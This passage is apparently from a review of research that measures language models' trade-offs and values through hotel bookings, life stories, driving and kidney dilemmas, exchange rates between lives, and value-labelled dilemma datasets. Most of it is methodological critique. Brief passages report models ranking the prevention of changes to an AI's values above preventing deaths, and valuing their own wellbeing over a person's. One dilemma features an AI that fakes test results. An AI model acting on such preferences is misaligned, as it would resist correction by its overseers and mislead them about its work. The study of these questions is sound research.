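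Five small open models picked the earlier option 88 to 100 per cent of the time, and Kireyev excluded them before estimating any preferences. Two of the other 23 did not respond usefully to price. For the 20 models with good estimates, the value of one extra point on the ten-point review score ranged from $68 to $1,071, a 16-fold range. It was $107 for GPT-5.4, near the bottom, and $222 and $500 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

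Kireyev found that models with higher scores on a public capability index chose more decisively (a correlation of 0.63), but capability did not predict how they traded price against quality.

The dollar values need some care. The formula uses the logarithm of price, so Kireyev computes a marginal rate at $250 a night:

value of a review point = (weight on review score / weight on log price) × $250.

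This works well for small improvements. For a whole point, the same weights imply that GPT-5.4 would accept a price increase from $250 to about $384, which is $134 rather than $107. For Phi-4 Mini, they imply a price about 72 times higher, far above the price of any room in the experiment. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the largest dollar figures.

Published estimates for people are mostly much lower than the median language model's $269 per review point. Studies of posted hotel prices put the value of a point at roughly $2 to $22, and models of actual bookings put it between zero and $61. But the human estimates come from different data and methods, and nobody has yet given people the same tasks.

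Changing the format for six of the models affected the dollar values a lot and the ranking less. Adding a brief description of the client raised the value of a review point for all six, from $70 to $215 for Gemma 2 9B. Written reasoning lowered that value for all five models that used it, from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini. The rank correlation with the original results was at least 0.89 when models answered immediately and at least 0.60 when they reasoned first. Weights from the two-option tasks correctly predicted 42 to 52 per cent of choices among five hotels, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

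### How much income for a longer life?

Choices about life and health are closer to moral dilemmas, although choosing a life for oneself is not itself a moral choice. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked 2,907 Americans and GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories. Each story covers a whole life in three to five paragraphs. One is about a folk musician who tours with her brothers and never marries.

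The team wrote 28 basic stories and varied five details in them. The main character dies between the ages of 60 and 90 and earns between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical household income for the job. Some versions mention hardship at work or good health, and the dates of birth and death also vary.

People did not agree much about which life was better. Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same one 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's answers predicted a random person's choice better than another person's choice did, with a correlation of 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first.

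One reason is that people answer noisily. When people answered the same pair again four weeks later, the correlation between their two answers was only 0.49. If people answer at random some fraction ν of the time and otherwise follow a fixed preference, this correlation should equal (1 − ν)², which gives ν = 30 per cent. The same calculation gives 9 per cent for GPT-5.4's immediate answers. After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs, or 92 per cent with reasoning, each with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Their formula treats the remaining pairs as coin flips, half of which would also match the majority.

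The team estimated trade-off rates by regressing choices on the differences between the two stories, with a separate term for each of the 28 basic stories. They then compared GPT-5.4's weights with people's. When the model answered immediately, its weight on income was 1.27 times the human weight and its weight on longevity was 1.84 times. Dividing 1.84 by 1.27 gives 1.45, so the model gave up about 45 per cent more income for a longer life than people did. When it reasoned first, the weights were 0.89 and 2.02 times the human ones, and its trade-off rate was 126 per cent higher than people's.

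For hardship at work, the model's rate was 32 per cent below people's in immediate answers and 75 per cent above it with reasoning. Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that they cannot reject equality between the model's and people's rates for the immediate answers. But the 95 per cent interval for the gap in longevity rates runs from about −2 to 91 per cent, so the data are also compatible with a model rate nearly twice people's. Across the six other OpenAI models they tested, the longevity gap ranged from −72 per cent for GPT-4o mini to +42 per cent for o3.

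The match was better for whole stories. Measured in units of income, GPT-5.4's immediate valuations of the 28 basic stories rose one for one with people's, and human valuations explained 84 per cent of their variation. With reasoning, the model's valuations rose by 1.28 units for each unit increase in people's, and human valuations explained 58 per cent of the variation. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting individual choices but worse at predicting what people would trade. The team suggests that reasoning draws attention to striking features of a story, while weighing income against years may depend more on intuition.

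In an earlier check, the team had mapped such a trade-off directly. They held one story fixed, varied the other across ten incomes and ten ages at death, and asked GPT-4o about each of the 100 combinations 50 times. The chance of choosing the varied story generally rose with both income and age, so the team could trace a boundary of combinations at which the model was nearly indifferent. This boundary was smooth for one pair of stories and irregular for another.

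All of these results depend on the role set by the prompt, which told the model that it was an adult American and asked which life it would prefer for itself. The rates are therefore best read as GPT-5.4's estimate of what Americans want. A model could estimate this accurately and still use a quite different rate when it decides on a user's behalf. Adding a respondent's age, family situation and attitudes changed the model's answers but did not make them much better predictions of that person's choices.

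### Passengers against pedestrians

Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, applied the method to a moral dilemma. A self-driving car's brakes fail, and it can either swerve into a barrier, which endangers its passengers, or drive on into pedestrians. Each group has two, four or six people and varies in its share of young people (aged 5 to 29), its share of women and its risk of death. The pedestrians cross either legally or illegally. All the combinations together give 3⁸ × 2, or 13,122, dilemmas. In these dilemmas, unlike in the Moral Machine scenarios for language models, the victims' attributes conflict.

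Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 but could estimate useful weights only for GPT-4. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did so nearly every time. They interpret this as a strong preference for protecting pedestrians. However, saving the pedestrians was always "Case 1", so a tendency to pick the first case would produce the same data.

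For GPT-4, a positive weight makes saving the passengers more likely.

| Attribute | Passengers | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| All young instead of none | 2.19 | −0.60 |
| All women instead of none | 1.16 | −0.77 |
| Risk of death, per 10 percentage points | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| One more person | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| One more expected death | 0.24 | −0.78 |

Expected deaths are the number of people times the risk, so adding a person also raises expected deaths. At a 40 per cent risk, an extra passenger adds 0.53 directly and 0.4 × 0.24 through expected deaths, or about 0.63 in total. Having a passenger group that is all young instead of all older has an effect of 2.19, the same as about 3.5 extra passengers (2.19/0.63).

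The weights published by Xu and colleagues imply that each extra pedestrian facing a 60 per cent risk has an effect of −0.55 on GPT-4's choices, nearly as large as the effect of an extra passenger. Xu and colleagues report no significant effect of the number of pedestrians because its weight, −0.08, is close to zero. But their formula also includes expected deaths, so that weight gives only the effect of an extra pedestrian who faces no risk.

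The constant of −10.1 is the predicted utility when both groups are empty and face no risk, and it includes any preference for the first case. The paper nevertheless treats it as GPT-4's built-in preference for pedestrians. A more meaningful comparison uses two groups of four, each half young and half female, with risks of 40 per cent for passengers and 60 per cent for pedestrians. For these groups, the formula gives GPT-4 less than a 1 per cent chance of saving the passengers, however the pedestrians cross.

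The weight on whether pedestrians cross legally is large, at 2.66, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the discussion, the models were less likely to spare jaywalkers, while the description of GPT-4's decision rules implies that it more readily sacrificed people who were crossing legally. The first is more plausible, since the second would mean that obeying the law made a pedestrian less worth saving.

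A second moral experiment suggests that models can agree with people on single attributes but trade them off differently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) described patients by age, drinking habits and general health. When patients differed in only one attribute, models almost always made the same choice as most people. When several differed, people tended to prioritize age, while many models prioritized low alcohol consumption. One attribute often decided the models' choices almost regardless of the others. People were more flexible and might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and was in very poor health.

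### What the rates have in common

The studies recover rates in different units and from models in different roles.

| Choice | Role in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong hotel rooms | Assistant deciding for a user | HK$849 to HK$1,874 for club access |
| New York hotels | Agent booking a room | $68 to $1,071 per review point |
| Reward now or later | Survey participant | No rate for GPT-3.5; about 170 to 220 per cent a year for GPT-4 |
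| Life stories | Adult American | From 72 per cent below to 126 per cent above people's rate for longevity |
| Car with failed brakes | Self-driving car | Usable weights for one model out of five |

The direction of a preference is much easier to recover than its size. Nearly every model that responded to the attributes preferred cheaper rooms, better reviews and longer lives, but the trade-off rates differ several-fold between models and sometimes between prompts. Reasoning does not consistently bring the rates closer to people's. It made GPT-4 more patient and lowered the value placed on hotel reviews, both towards human levels, but moved the value GPT-5.4 placed on longevity further from them.

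The two hotel studies and the study of delayed rewards test the method and the models' buying habits, not their moral values. The life stories fall in between. The income people would give up for a longer life matters for public decisions such as speed limits, but even an accurate estimate of this rate from a model doesn't show what the model would sacrifice for someone else. Only the driving and kidney experiments test who the models think should be saved at another person's expense.

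Honesty would be a natural attribute to study next, since the dilemmas of Yuan and colleagues already give it a downside. The hotel results suggest that any trade-off rate for honesty estimated from these dilemmas would need to be tested to see whether it changes when the downside falls on a different party.

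## Can a model's exchange rates between lives be measured?

The best-known trade-off rates for language models are about human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The team derived these rates, which GPT-4o never stated, by scoring whole outcomes, as in the Thurstonian models described earlier, and then fitting a curve to the scores.

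### Scoring 500 outcomes

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presented two of them as observations about the world, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team tested 18 open and five proprietary models, all released by the end of 2024. Each model answered each question 20 times at a temperature of 1, ten times with the outcomes in each order. The team averaged the two orders and interpreted always answering "A", whatever the order, as indifference.

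Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and the team asked about only 8,965 of them. They began by comparing each outcome with two others picked at random, and fitted a Thurstonian model with a mean and a variance for every outcome. Then they added pairs in batches of 500 and refitted the model after each batch, favouring pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

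Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by using the scores to predict the preferred outcome in random pairs they had held back. In the later version of their paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, they report that the scores predicted GPT-4o's preference in 92.0 per cent of these pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, prediction accuracy correlated at 0.76 with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

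An accuracy of 92 per cent is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers follow a common ranking. It is much weaker evidence about exchange rates, because accuracy measures only whether the scores predict the preferred option, not how strong the preference is. Random pairs from such a varied list are also often easy, like the kayak and the asteroid.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the scores. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long extracts from software projects. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores from the different versions were highly correlated. Scores at different temperatures were also correlated, at above 0.99.

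### From scores to exchange rates

To compare lives, the team scored outcomes in which different numbers of people from a given group are saved from terminal illness. For each group, they fitted the curve

U(N) = *a* ln N + *b*,

where N is the number of people saved. The intercept *b* is the score for saving one person, since ln 1 = 0. The slope *a* measures the response to numbers, and each doubling of N adds about 0.69*a* to the score.

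Suppose the curves for Americans and Japanese people have the same slope *a* and intercepts *b*₁ and *b*₂. Saving N₁ Americans has the same score as saving N₂ Japanese people when *a* ln N₁ + *b*₁ = *a* ln N₂ + *b*₂, and so

N₁/N₂ = exp( (*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a* ).

The exchange rate is extremely sensitive to the slope, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The table compares two invented models, both with an intercept gap of 0.7 in favour of Japanese people. It uses the simplest Thurstonian model, in which the probability of choosing an option is Φ of the difference in scores.

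| Slope *a* | Chance of saving one Japanese person over one American | Chance of saving ten Americans over one American | Americans per Japanese person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 99% | 2.0 |
| 0.35 | 76% | 79% | 7.4 |

Both models favour the Japanese person equally often when the numbers are equal. The rate of 7.4 comes from a response to numbers so weak that the model would save one American rather than ten a fifth of the time. Given a choice between one Japanese person and five Americans, it would save the Japanese person only about 55 per cent of the time. A rate that suggests a strong bias can therefore come from a model that is nearly indifferent over a wide range of numbers.

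The formula also treats nationality as a fixed bonus, because the groups differ only in their intercepts, which don't grow with the number of people. Saving one more person raises the score by about *a*/N in any group, so at equal numbers an extra American adds as much as an extra Japanese person. Economists usually define a trade-off rate by such small changes, which would make the rate here one to one. "Ten Americans for one Japanese person" describes a swap of whole groups, and a model that merely reacted to the name of a country could produce it.

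If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many people are being compared. Suppose the slope is 0.35 for Americans and 0.5 for Japanese people, with the same intercept gap of 0.7. One Japanese person then matches about 7 Americans, but a hundred Japanese people match about 5,300 Americans, or 53 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one figure per pair of groups, which is easier to report but hides any change in the rate with the number of people.

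They report that logarithmic curves often fit very closely, and they drop any group whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. That limit still allows a typical error of 0.22 for a single outcome, which at a slope of 0.35 is equivalent to multiplying the number of people by 1.9.

The robustness checks leave similar room for error, because scores can correlate highly between versions of a prompt even when the exchange rates double or halve. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and a new wording shifts each group's scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The old and new scores would have a correlation of about 0.98. But the gap between two groups would typically move by 0.28, which would multiply or divide their exchange rate by 1.3 at a slope of 1 and by 2.2 at a slope of 0.35.

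The same arithmetic applies to the team's rates for named individuals, which compare years of healthy life given to different people and to AI systems. These rates span several orders of magnitude. The study's fitted scores range from about −3 to 3, and at a slope of 0.35, a gap of 4.8 between two scores is enough to produce a rate of a million to one.

### Spelling out who dies

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic reran its released code and posted the results in an online discussion, where Mazeika replied. The critic accepted that the answers had a real structure but doubted that GPT-4o's interpretation of the questions matched the paper's. A prompt might offer "600 Christians are saved from terminal illness" and "500 Muslims are saved from terminal illness" without saying that the group not chosen dies. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the one it rates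 as better news.

The critic therefore rewrote each option to state what happens to both groups. In the new version, either 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, or 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. The following table gives the value of one life for GPT-4o under each wording.

| Group | Compared with | Original wording | Both outcomes stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerians | One Japanese person | 1.87 | 1.21 |
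| Americans | One Japanese person | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | One atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians | One atheist | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The number of American lives per Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the number of Christian lives per atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The rate between Americans and Nigerians, which follows from the same figures, fell from about 12 to 2. The order of the groups stayed the same, but the critic was unsure whether the remaining differences were larger than the noise.

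The fall has several possible explanations. GPT-4o may have interpreted only the new wording as putting lives at stake on both sides. The numbers may also have had more effect on its choices. If the slope rose by a factor of 3.4 and the intercept gap stayed the same, the rate would fall from 6.2 to 1.7 without any change in how GPT-4o responds to nationality. Or the new wording may have cancelled out a reaction to the names of the groups, since both options now contain both names. Separating these explanations would require the slopes and intercepts under each wording as well as the rates.

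The critic raised a related doubt about the finding that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The prompt for that comparison refers to GPT-4o as "you". In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini valued years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when the prompt also described "you" as an AI assistant. It valued them even less when they went to an AI assistant and the prompt didn't use the word "you". The high value may therefore be due more to the word "you", which usually refers to a person, than to the AI system.

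### What the replies save

Mazeika's main reply was that the prompts were meant to compare pieces of news. On this account, the model evaluates the state of the world that each piece of news implies, relative to some baseline. Adding that the other group dies changes the states being compared, so we should expect different scores.

This supports treating the scores as a consistent ranking of news, but it does not support the most striking interpretation of the rates. The critic gave malaria as an example. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is plainly good, but news that an American has recovered from it also suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States. Someone who values both lives equally could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria. If the prompts measure preferences between pieces of news, a rate of ten to one does not show that GPT-4o values an American life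 at a tenth of a Japanese one, or that it would act on such a rate when allocating medicine.

Mazeika answered that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the study's prompts carry no such extra information. That makes the malaria example less relevant, though a model might still infer something about a country from the number of patients. Mazeika also argued that when both options are about saving lives, the prompt already makes it fairly clear that only one group survives, particularly when it adds "who would otherwise die".

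This argument is hard to reconcile with the earlier reply. If the original prompt already implied that the other group dies, the critic was asking the same question more explicitly, and the rates depend heavily on wording. If it didn't, the published rates are not exchanges of one life for another. The critic also asked whether the published rates came from prompts that included the words "who would otherwise die", since the released code appeared to load results from prompts without them. The discussion ended soon afterwards. Mazeika had said earlier that adding the words made little difference to the size of the scores.

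Mazeika also replied that letting a model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to one, but gave no figures. Mazeika compared this to the difference between fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. If reasoning has this effect, the ten-to-one rates are still a valid finding about immediate answers, but a poor guide to a model that reasons before it decides, as most current models can. The effect also fits the arithmetic above, since reasoning could make a model take more account of the numbers, which would steepen the slope and bring every rate closer to one.

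They also disagreed about how to estimate the scores. The critic noticed that the fitted scores sometimes misordered obvious pairs, such as ranking $600,000 above $800,000, although models seemed to get such pairs right when asked directly. The critic suggested building the logarithmic curve into the original fit, or at least requiring that more of a good thing never scores lower than less of it. Mazeika preferred to score the outcomes freely and then see whether a curve fits, because this tests the curve instead of assuming it. Asking about every pair often put the sums of money in the right order, and Mazeika recalled that scores from a partial set of pairs correlated with scores from the full set at between 0.90 and 0.97.

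Scoring the outcomes freely is the better way to learn whether the curve is right, but the critic's suggestion has an advantage for estimating a rate. If a model always saves ten Americans over one when asked directly, the fit should include that preference. Otherwise, errors in the separate scores can flatten the slope and inflate the rate.

A rerun on a closed model can disagree with the original because the model's answers to the same prompt can change. The critic had found that GPT-4o mini gave a 68 per cent chance to taking $30 over saving a Muslim's life, though it almost always saved the life when the order of the options was reversed. When Mazeika tried the prompt, the model chose the life more than 95 per cent of the time. The critic reran the same prompt and saw the probabilities jump between about 60 per cent for the money and about 90 per cent for the life. Mazeika pointed out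 that sums of money ended up at the bottom of the full ranking anyway, so this inconsistency did not affect the rates between lives. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found a similar change on a larger scale. GPT-4o's rate of answering "Yes" to one trolley problem fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, with the same prompt and model version.

In the later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues keep the ten-to-one rate for American and Japanese lives and still call the biases morally concerning, but they move the exchange rates from the main text to an appendix. In a new section on limitations, they write that the prompts don't specify a baseline, so each model may assume a different one. Their example is a model that treats cancer as already cured and so assigns little value to news of a cure. They report little distortion in practice and treat the problem as one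 of comparing models. The reframing experiment suggests that an unstated baseline can also affect comparisons between groups within one model.

### Rates for newer models

In October 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to models released that year and compared lives by race, sex, immigration status and religion. Some of the rates were even more extreme than GPT-4o's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person about an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but white people only about a twentieth as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 showed much the same pattern. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was roughly even-handed across race and sex.

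The blogger interpreted the rates as the models' implicit values and suspected that xAI had deliberately produced Grok's equality. The immigration results suggest that the rates may instead reflect wording, because the list of groups included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked undocumented immigrants first and illegal aliens second from last, just above US immigration (ICE) officers. GPT-5 valued most kinds of immigrant about equally, but the published rates imply that it valued illegal aliens about an eleventh as much as legal immigrants.

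A model that weighed only the lives of the people described would value them the same under either name, so the results show that the tone of a description can change a rate by a factor of ten or more. People who call immigrants "illegal aliens" often hold a particular view of them, and the model may be responding to that association. The rates for race could include a similar effect, since the names of racial groups appear in different contexts in the texts that models learn from. A reaction to names might still lead to unfair decisions, but it would vary with how a user described the people involved, unlike a fixed value on their lives.

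Haiku's most extreme rate, about 7,000 ICE agents per undocumented immigrant, also shows the effect of a logarithmic curve. With a slope of 0.35, an intercept gap of only 3.1 produces that rate. A gap that size means the model almost always saves the immigrant when the numbers are equal. It doesn't show what the model would do with 7,000 agents on the other side unless the questions include numbers that large.

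The order of the groups also differs between models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one model's fitted scores for religious groups placed saving 1,000 Christians first, ahead of saving 1,000 atheists, whereas GPT-4o had ranked Christians well below atheists.

### The same lives in an essay and a video script

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough repeat of the original experiment, kept the comparisons but varied the task in which they appeared. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared outcomes while supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth version, they answered the question without a writing task. The models reasoned in up to 768 tokens before choosing.

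The team reduced the list to 50 outcomes so they could ask about each of the 1,225 pairs 20 times in every one of the five contexts. The outcomes included preventing a death in each of seven world regions, sums of money, saving animals and stopping an AI system from being shut down. They set the score of "no change" to zero in every context.

The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Among the outcomes about human lives, the correlation was 0.88. Some of the changes concern the questions safety researchers care about most. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

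Trhlik and colleagues then divided the score of one outcome by the score of another in each of the five contexts, and compared the largest and smallest ratios. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For human lives against money, the largest ratio was 1.89 times the smallest. Comparing only the extremes exaggerates the typical difference between contexts, and noise alone would produce some of the gap. Between two contexts, the median pair's ratio changed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

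These ratios compare scores, not amounts of money, so they are not exchange rates in the original paper's sense. Trhlik and colleagues interpret the 1.89 as meaning that the monetary value of a life can nearly double from one context to another, but the change in dollars can be much larger than the change in the ratio. Suppose a model gives $1 million a score of 1.0 and $100 million a score of 1.5. On a logarithmic curve, a life with a score of 1.5 is worth $100 million, and a life with a score of 2.0 is worth $10 billion. Between the two, the ratio of the life's score to that of $1 million rises by only a third, while the life's value in dollars rises a hundredfold. The true exchange rates could therefore vary by much more than a factor of 1.89.

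The study shows that the scores still depend on context when models use reasoning. It doesn't test Mazeika's narrower point that reasoning brings rates between groups closer to one, because it reports how much the ratios change, not how far the rates are from one. The team also leaves open whether the context changes what a model prefers or only what it expects the reader of an essay or a Reddit post to want.

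A more direct experiment could avoid most of these problems. A researcher could ask a model to save either one Japanese person or N Americans, state that the other group will die, and raise N from 1 to 20. The exchange rate is the N at which the model is indifferent, so the researcher would not need to fit a curve or score unrelated outcomes. Repeating the series with 10 and 100 Japanese people would show whether the rate depends on the number of people, and repeating it with two names for the same group would show how much of the rate is due to the name.

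## Can value weights be read from dilemmas written as stories?

In an attribute experiment, the researcher decides in advance which features each option has. Many studies of language models' values instead start from a short story that ends with a choice between two actions. Usually another language model labels each action with the values behind it. The researchers then ask the model they are studying to choose, and count the choice as a win for the values attached to the chosen action.

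In one dilemma from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a guest dislikes a dish that a friend has worked hard to cook. The paper labels eating it with the friend's care and leaving it with the guest's honesty, so a model that recommends eating it has put care above honesty. Because the labels don't record how much of each value is at stake, even a perfect set of weights would show only how much one value counts against another when both are present, not a rate such as three lives per lie.

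### Who writes the stories and who labels them

GPT-4 generated nearly all of the content in *DailyDilemmas*. It turned everyday acts into dilemmas, wrote a bad outcome for each action, and listed the people involved and the values that might motivate them. *DailyDilemmas* kept the 301 values that appeared in at least 100 of the more than 50,000 dilemmas, then drew 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360.

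*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to situations that an AI system might face. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded 1,040 yes-or-no questions from an older safety test into more than 10,000 stories, called AIRiskDilemmas, and the team used 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system discovers that another has been faking its test results, but shutting down the second system would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude also listed the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes, which the team had drawn from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

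*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's questions. GPT-4o labeled each option with one core value behind it, producing 2,288 different values. The team grouped these into four categories: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

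*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) used labels chosen in advance to generate its stories. The labels were four conflicts from a 1996 book by Rushworth Kidder: truth against loyalty, individual against community, short term against long term, and justice against mercy. Given a setting and a conflict, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote stories with one action on each side. This produced 1,730 usable dilemmas.

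### From choices to scores

The *DailyDilemmas* score for a value *v* is

score(*v*) = (times selected − times neglected) / (times *v* appears).

If 100 actions carry the label "honesty" and a model chooses 55 of them, honesty scores +10 per cent. The score doesn't adjust for the values on the other side of each dilemma, so a value that is mostly set against weak ones will look strong. With 301 values there are 45,150 possible pairs, so most pairs can appear only rarely, if at all, in 1,360 dilemmas.

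Chen and colleagues avoid this by reducing the list to four values and comparing them in pairs. R*ᵢⱼ* is the share of dilemmas between values *i* and *j* in which the model picks the option labelled *i*, and a value's overall winning rate is the average of its three pairwise rates. Chiu, Wang and colleagues use Elo ratings, a chess system based on the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A value rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the dilemmas between them. Elo therefore adjusts for how strong the competing values are, but it assumes that one number per value can predict the results of every pairing.

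The most consistent result from AIRiskDilemmas was that the leading models of spring 2025 all ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. The rank of care varied more, from the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 to tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *DailyDilemmas*, which tested six models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored +9.4 per cent on truthfulness and Mixtral 8x7B scored −9.7 per cent. The difference is smaller than these scores suggest, because GPT-4 Turbo chose the truthful action about 55 per cent of the time and Mixtral about 45 per cent.

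Narrower conclusions can rest on very few choices. Chiu, Jiang and Choi report that GPT-4 Turbo preferred disclosing information to protecting privacy, contrary to OpenAI's principle. They base this on weighted counts of 7.5 and 6.0.

On the Reddit dilemmas, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose growth significantly more often than connection, which had the lowest winning rate for every model. Chen and colleagues worry that advice from such models could push many people towards self-development and away from relationships. But the choice of dilemmas could also explain the result. People tend to ask strangers about a friendship when something has gone wrong with it, so the option labelled "connection" may often mean staying close to somebody who has behaved badly, which a model could advise against even if it valued friendship highly.

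*Right vs. Right* found the strongest preferences. Models up to mid-2024 chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, the long term over the short term 84 per cent, and the community over the individual 72 per cent. (In the fourth conflict, justice against mercy, the paper reports a 68 per cent preference, but for mercy in its results section and for justice in its summary.) These figures include only stories in which a model made the same choice under four versions of the question, which the best models did in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of cases. Excluding the other stories makes preferences look stronger. If a model is consistent on 70 per cent of stories and picks truth in 93 per cent of those, but splits evenly on the others, it chooses truth 80 per cent of the time overall.

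### How good are the labels?

Most teams checked their labels by asking people whether the labels were reasonable. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, two authors read GPT-4o's justification for each of 800 labels and accepted 92 per cent. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), twelve people answered yes or no to a model's labels for 120 dilemmas and approved more than 80 per cent. For AIRiskDilemmas, annotators rated how well each value supported its action and gave an average of 4.25 out of 5.

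This kind of check is easy to pass, because raters can accept a label when others would be equally reasonable, and they won't notice a value missing from the list. Agreement is much lower when people have to choose the labels themselves. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators picked the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, choosing from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. They picked the same value 62 per cent of the time, even though the study included only texts on which two language models had already agreed.

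Twenty language models matched the reference label for 68 per cent of the same texts. They mislabelled universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to us) in 29.5 per cent of cases, but made the reverse error in only 2.9 per cent. Suppose a model chooses 80 out of 100 universalist options and 50 out of 100 benevolent ones. With those error rates, the choice rates calculated from the labels would be 79 per cent for universalism and 57 per cent for benevolence, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to 22. More dilemmas would not correct this, because the errors don't cancel out.

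The best evidence on how much labels matter comes from medicine. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of GPT-5.2. They labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or being neutral towards (0) each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then fitted a logit to the differences between the two options' scores, which makes this the closest of the story studies here to a proper choice model. Physicians also filtered the dilemmas more strictly than in most studies, rejecting 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed, often because the answer depended on clinical evidence rather than values, or because the conflict didn't fit the four values.

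Eight physicians then labelled all 50 cases again without seeing the original labels. Any two of them agreed on 59 per cent of labels, and most disagreements were over whether an option involved a value at all. A clear majority chose a different label from the original in only 38 of 400 places, and the team changed only those labels. When the team refitted the logit to the same choices with the revised labels, the top value stayed the same for 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for 2.

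Comparisons between choosers changed less when the labels changed. Ranking the models by how far their profiles were from that of 25 physicians gave a similar order under both sets of labels (a rank correlation of 0.79). This is probably because a wrong label distorts the estimates for every chooser, so part of the error cancels when we compare them. The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro is closer than GPT-5.2 to these physicians is therefore safer than the conclusion that GPT-5.2 gives the most weight to beneficence.

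### Values that come in bundles

Correct labels can still leave the weights undetermined. Suppose that in a set of stories the honest action is nearly always the brave one too, because telling the truth means standing up to a boss or a friend. If a model picks the honest and brave action over one that carries neither value 80 per cent of the time, the two weights in a logit must add up to about 1.4, but the answers don't determine how to divide that total between honesty and bravery.

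| Weight on honesty | Weight on courage | Honest and brave | Honest only | Brave only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 | 1.4 | 80% | 50% | 80% |

All three rows fit the stories equally well and differ only in the last two columns. Testing those differences requires stories that separate honesty from courage, such as an anonymous tip-off, where honesty takes no courage, or a prisoner who bravely lies to the guards to protect a friend. A win count doesn't show this problem. It gives honesty and courage the same high score, so a reader will conclude that the model values both.

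When two values usually appear together, a few stories with only one of them are not enough to estimate their separate weights precisely. If 95 stories combine honesty with another value, five involve honesty alone, and choices in those five are close to even, the 95 per cent confidence interval for honesty's weight extends about 1.75 on either side of the estimate. That is more than the combined weight of both values.

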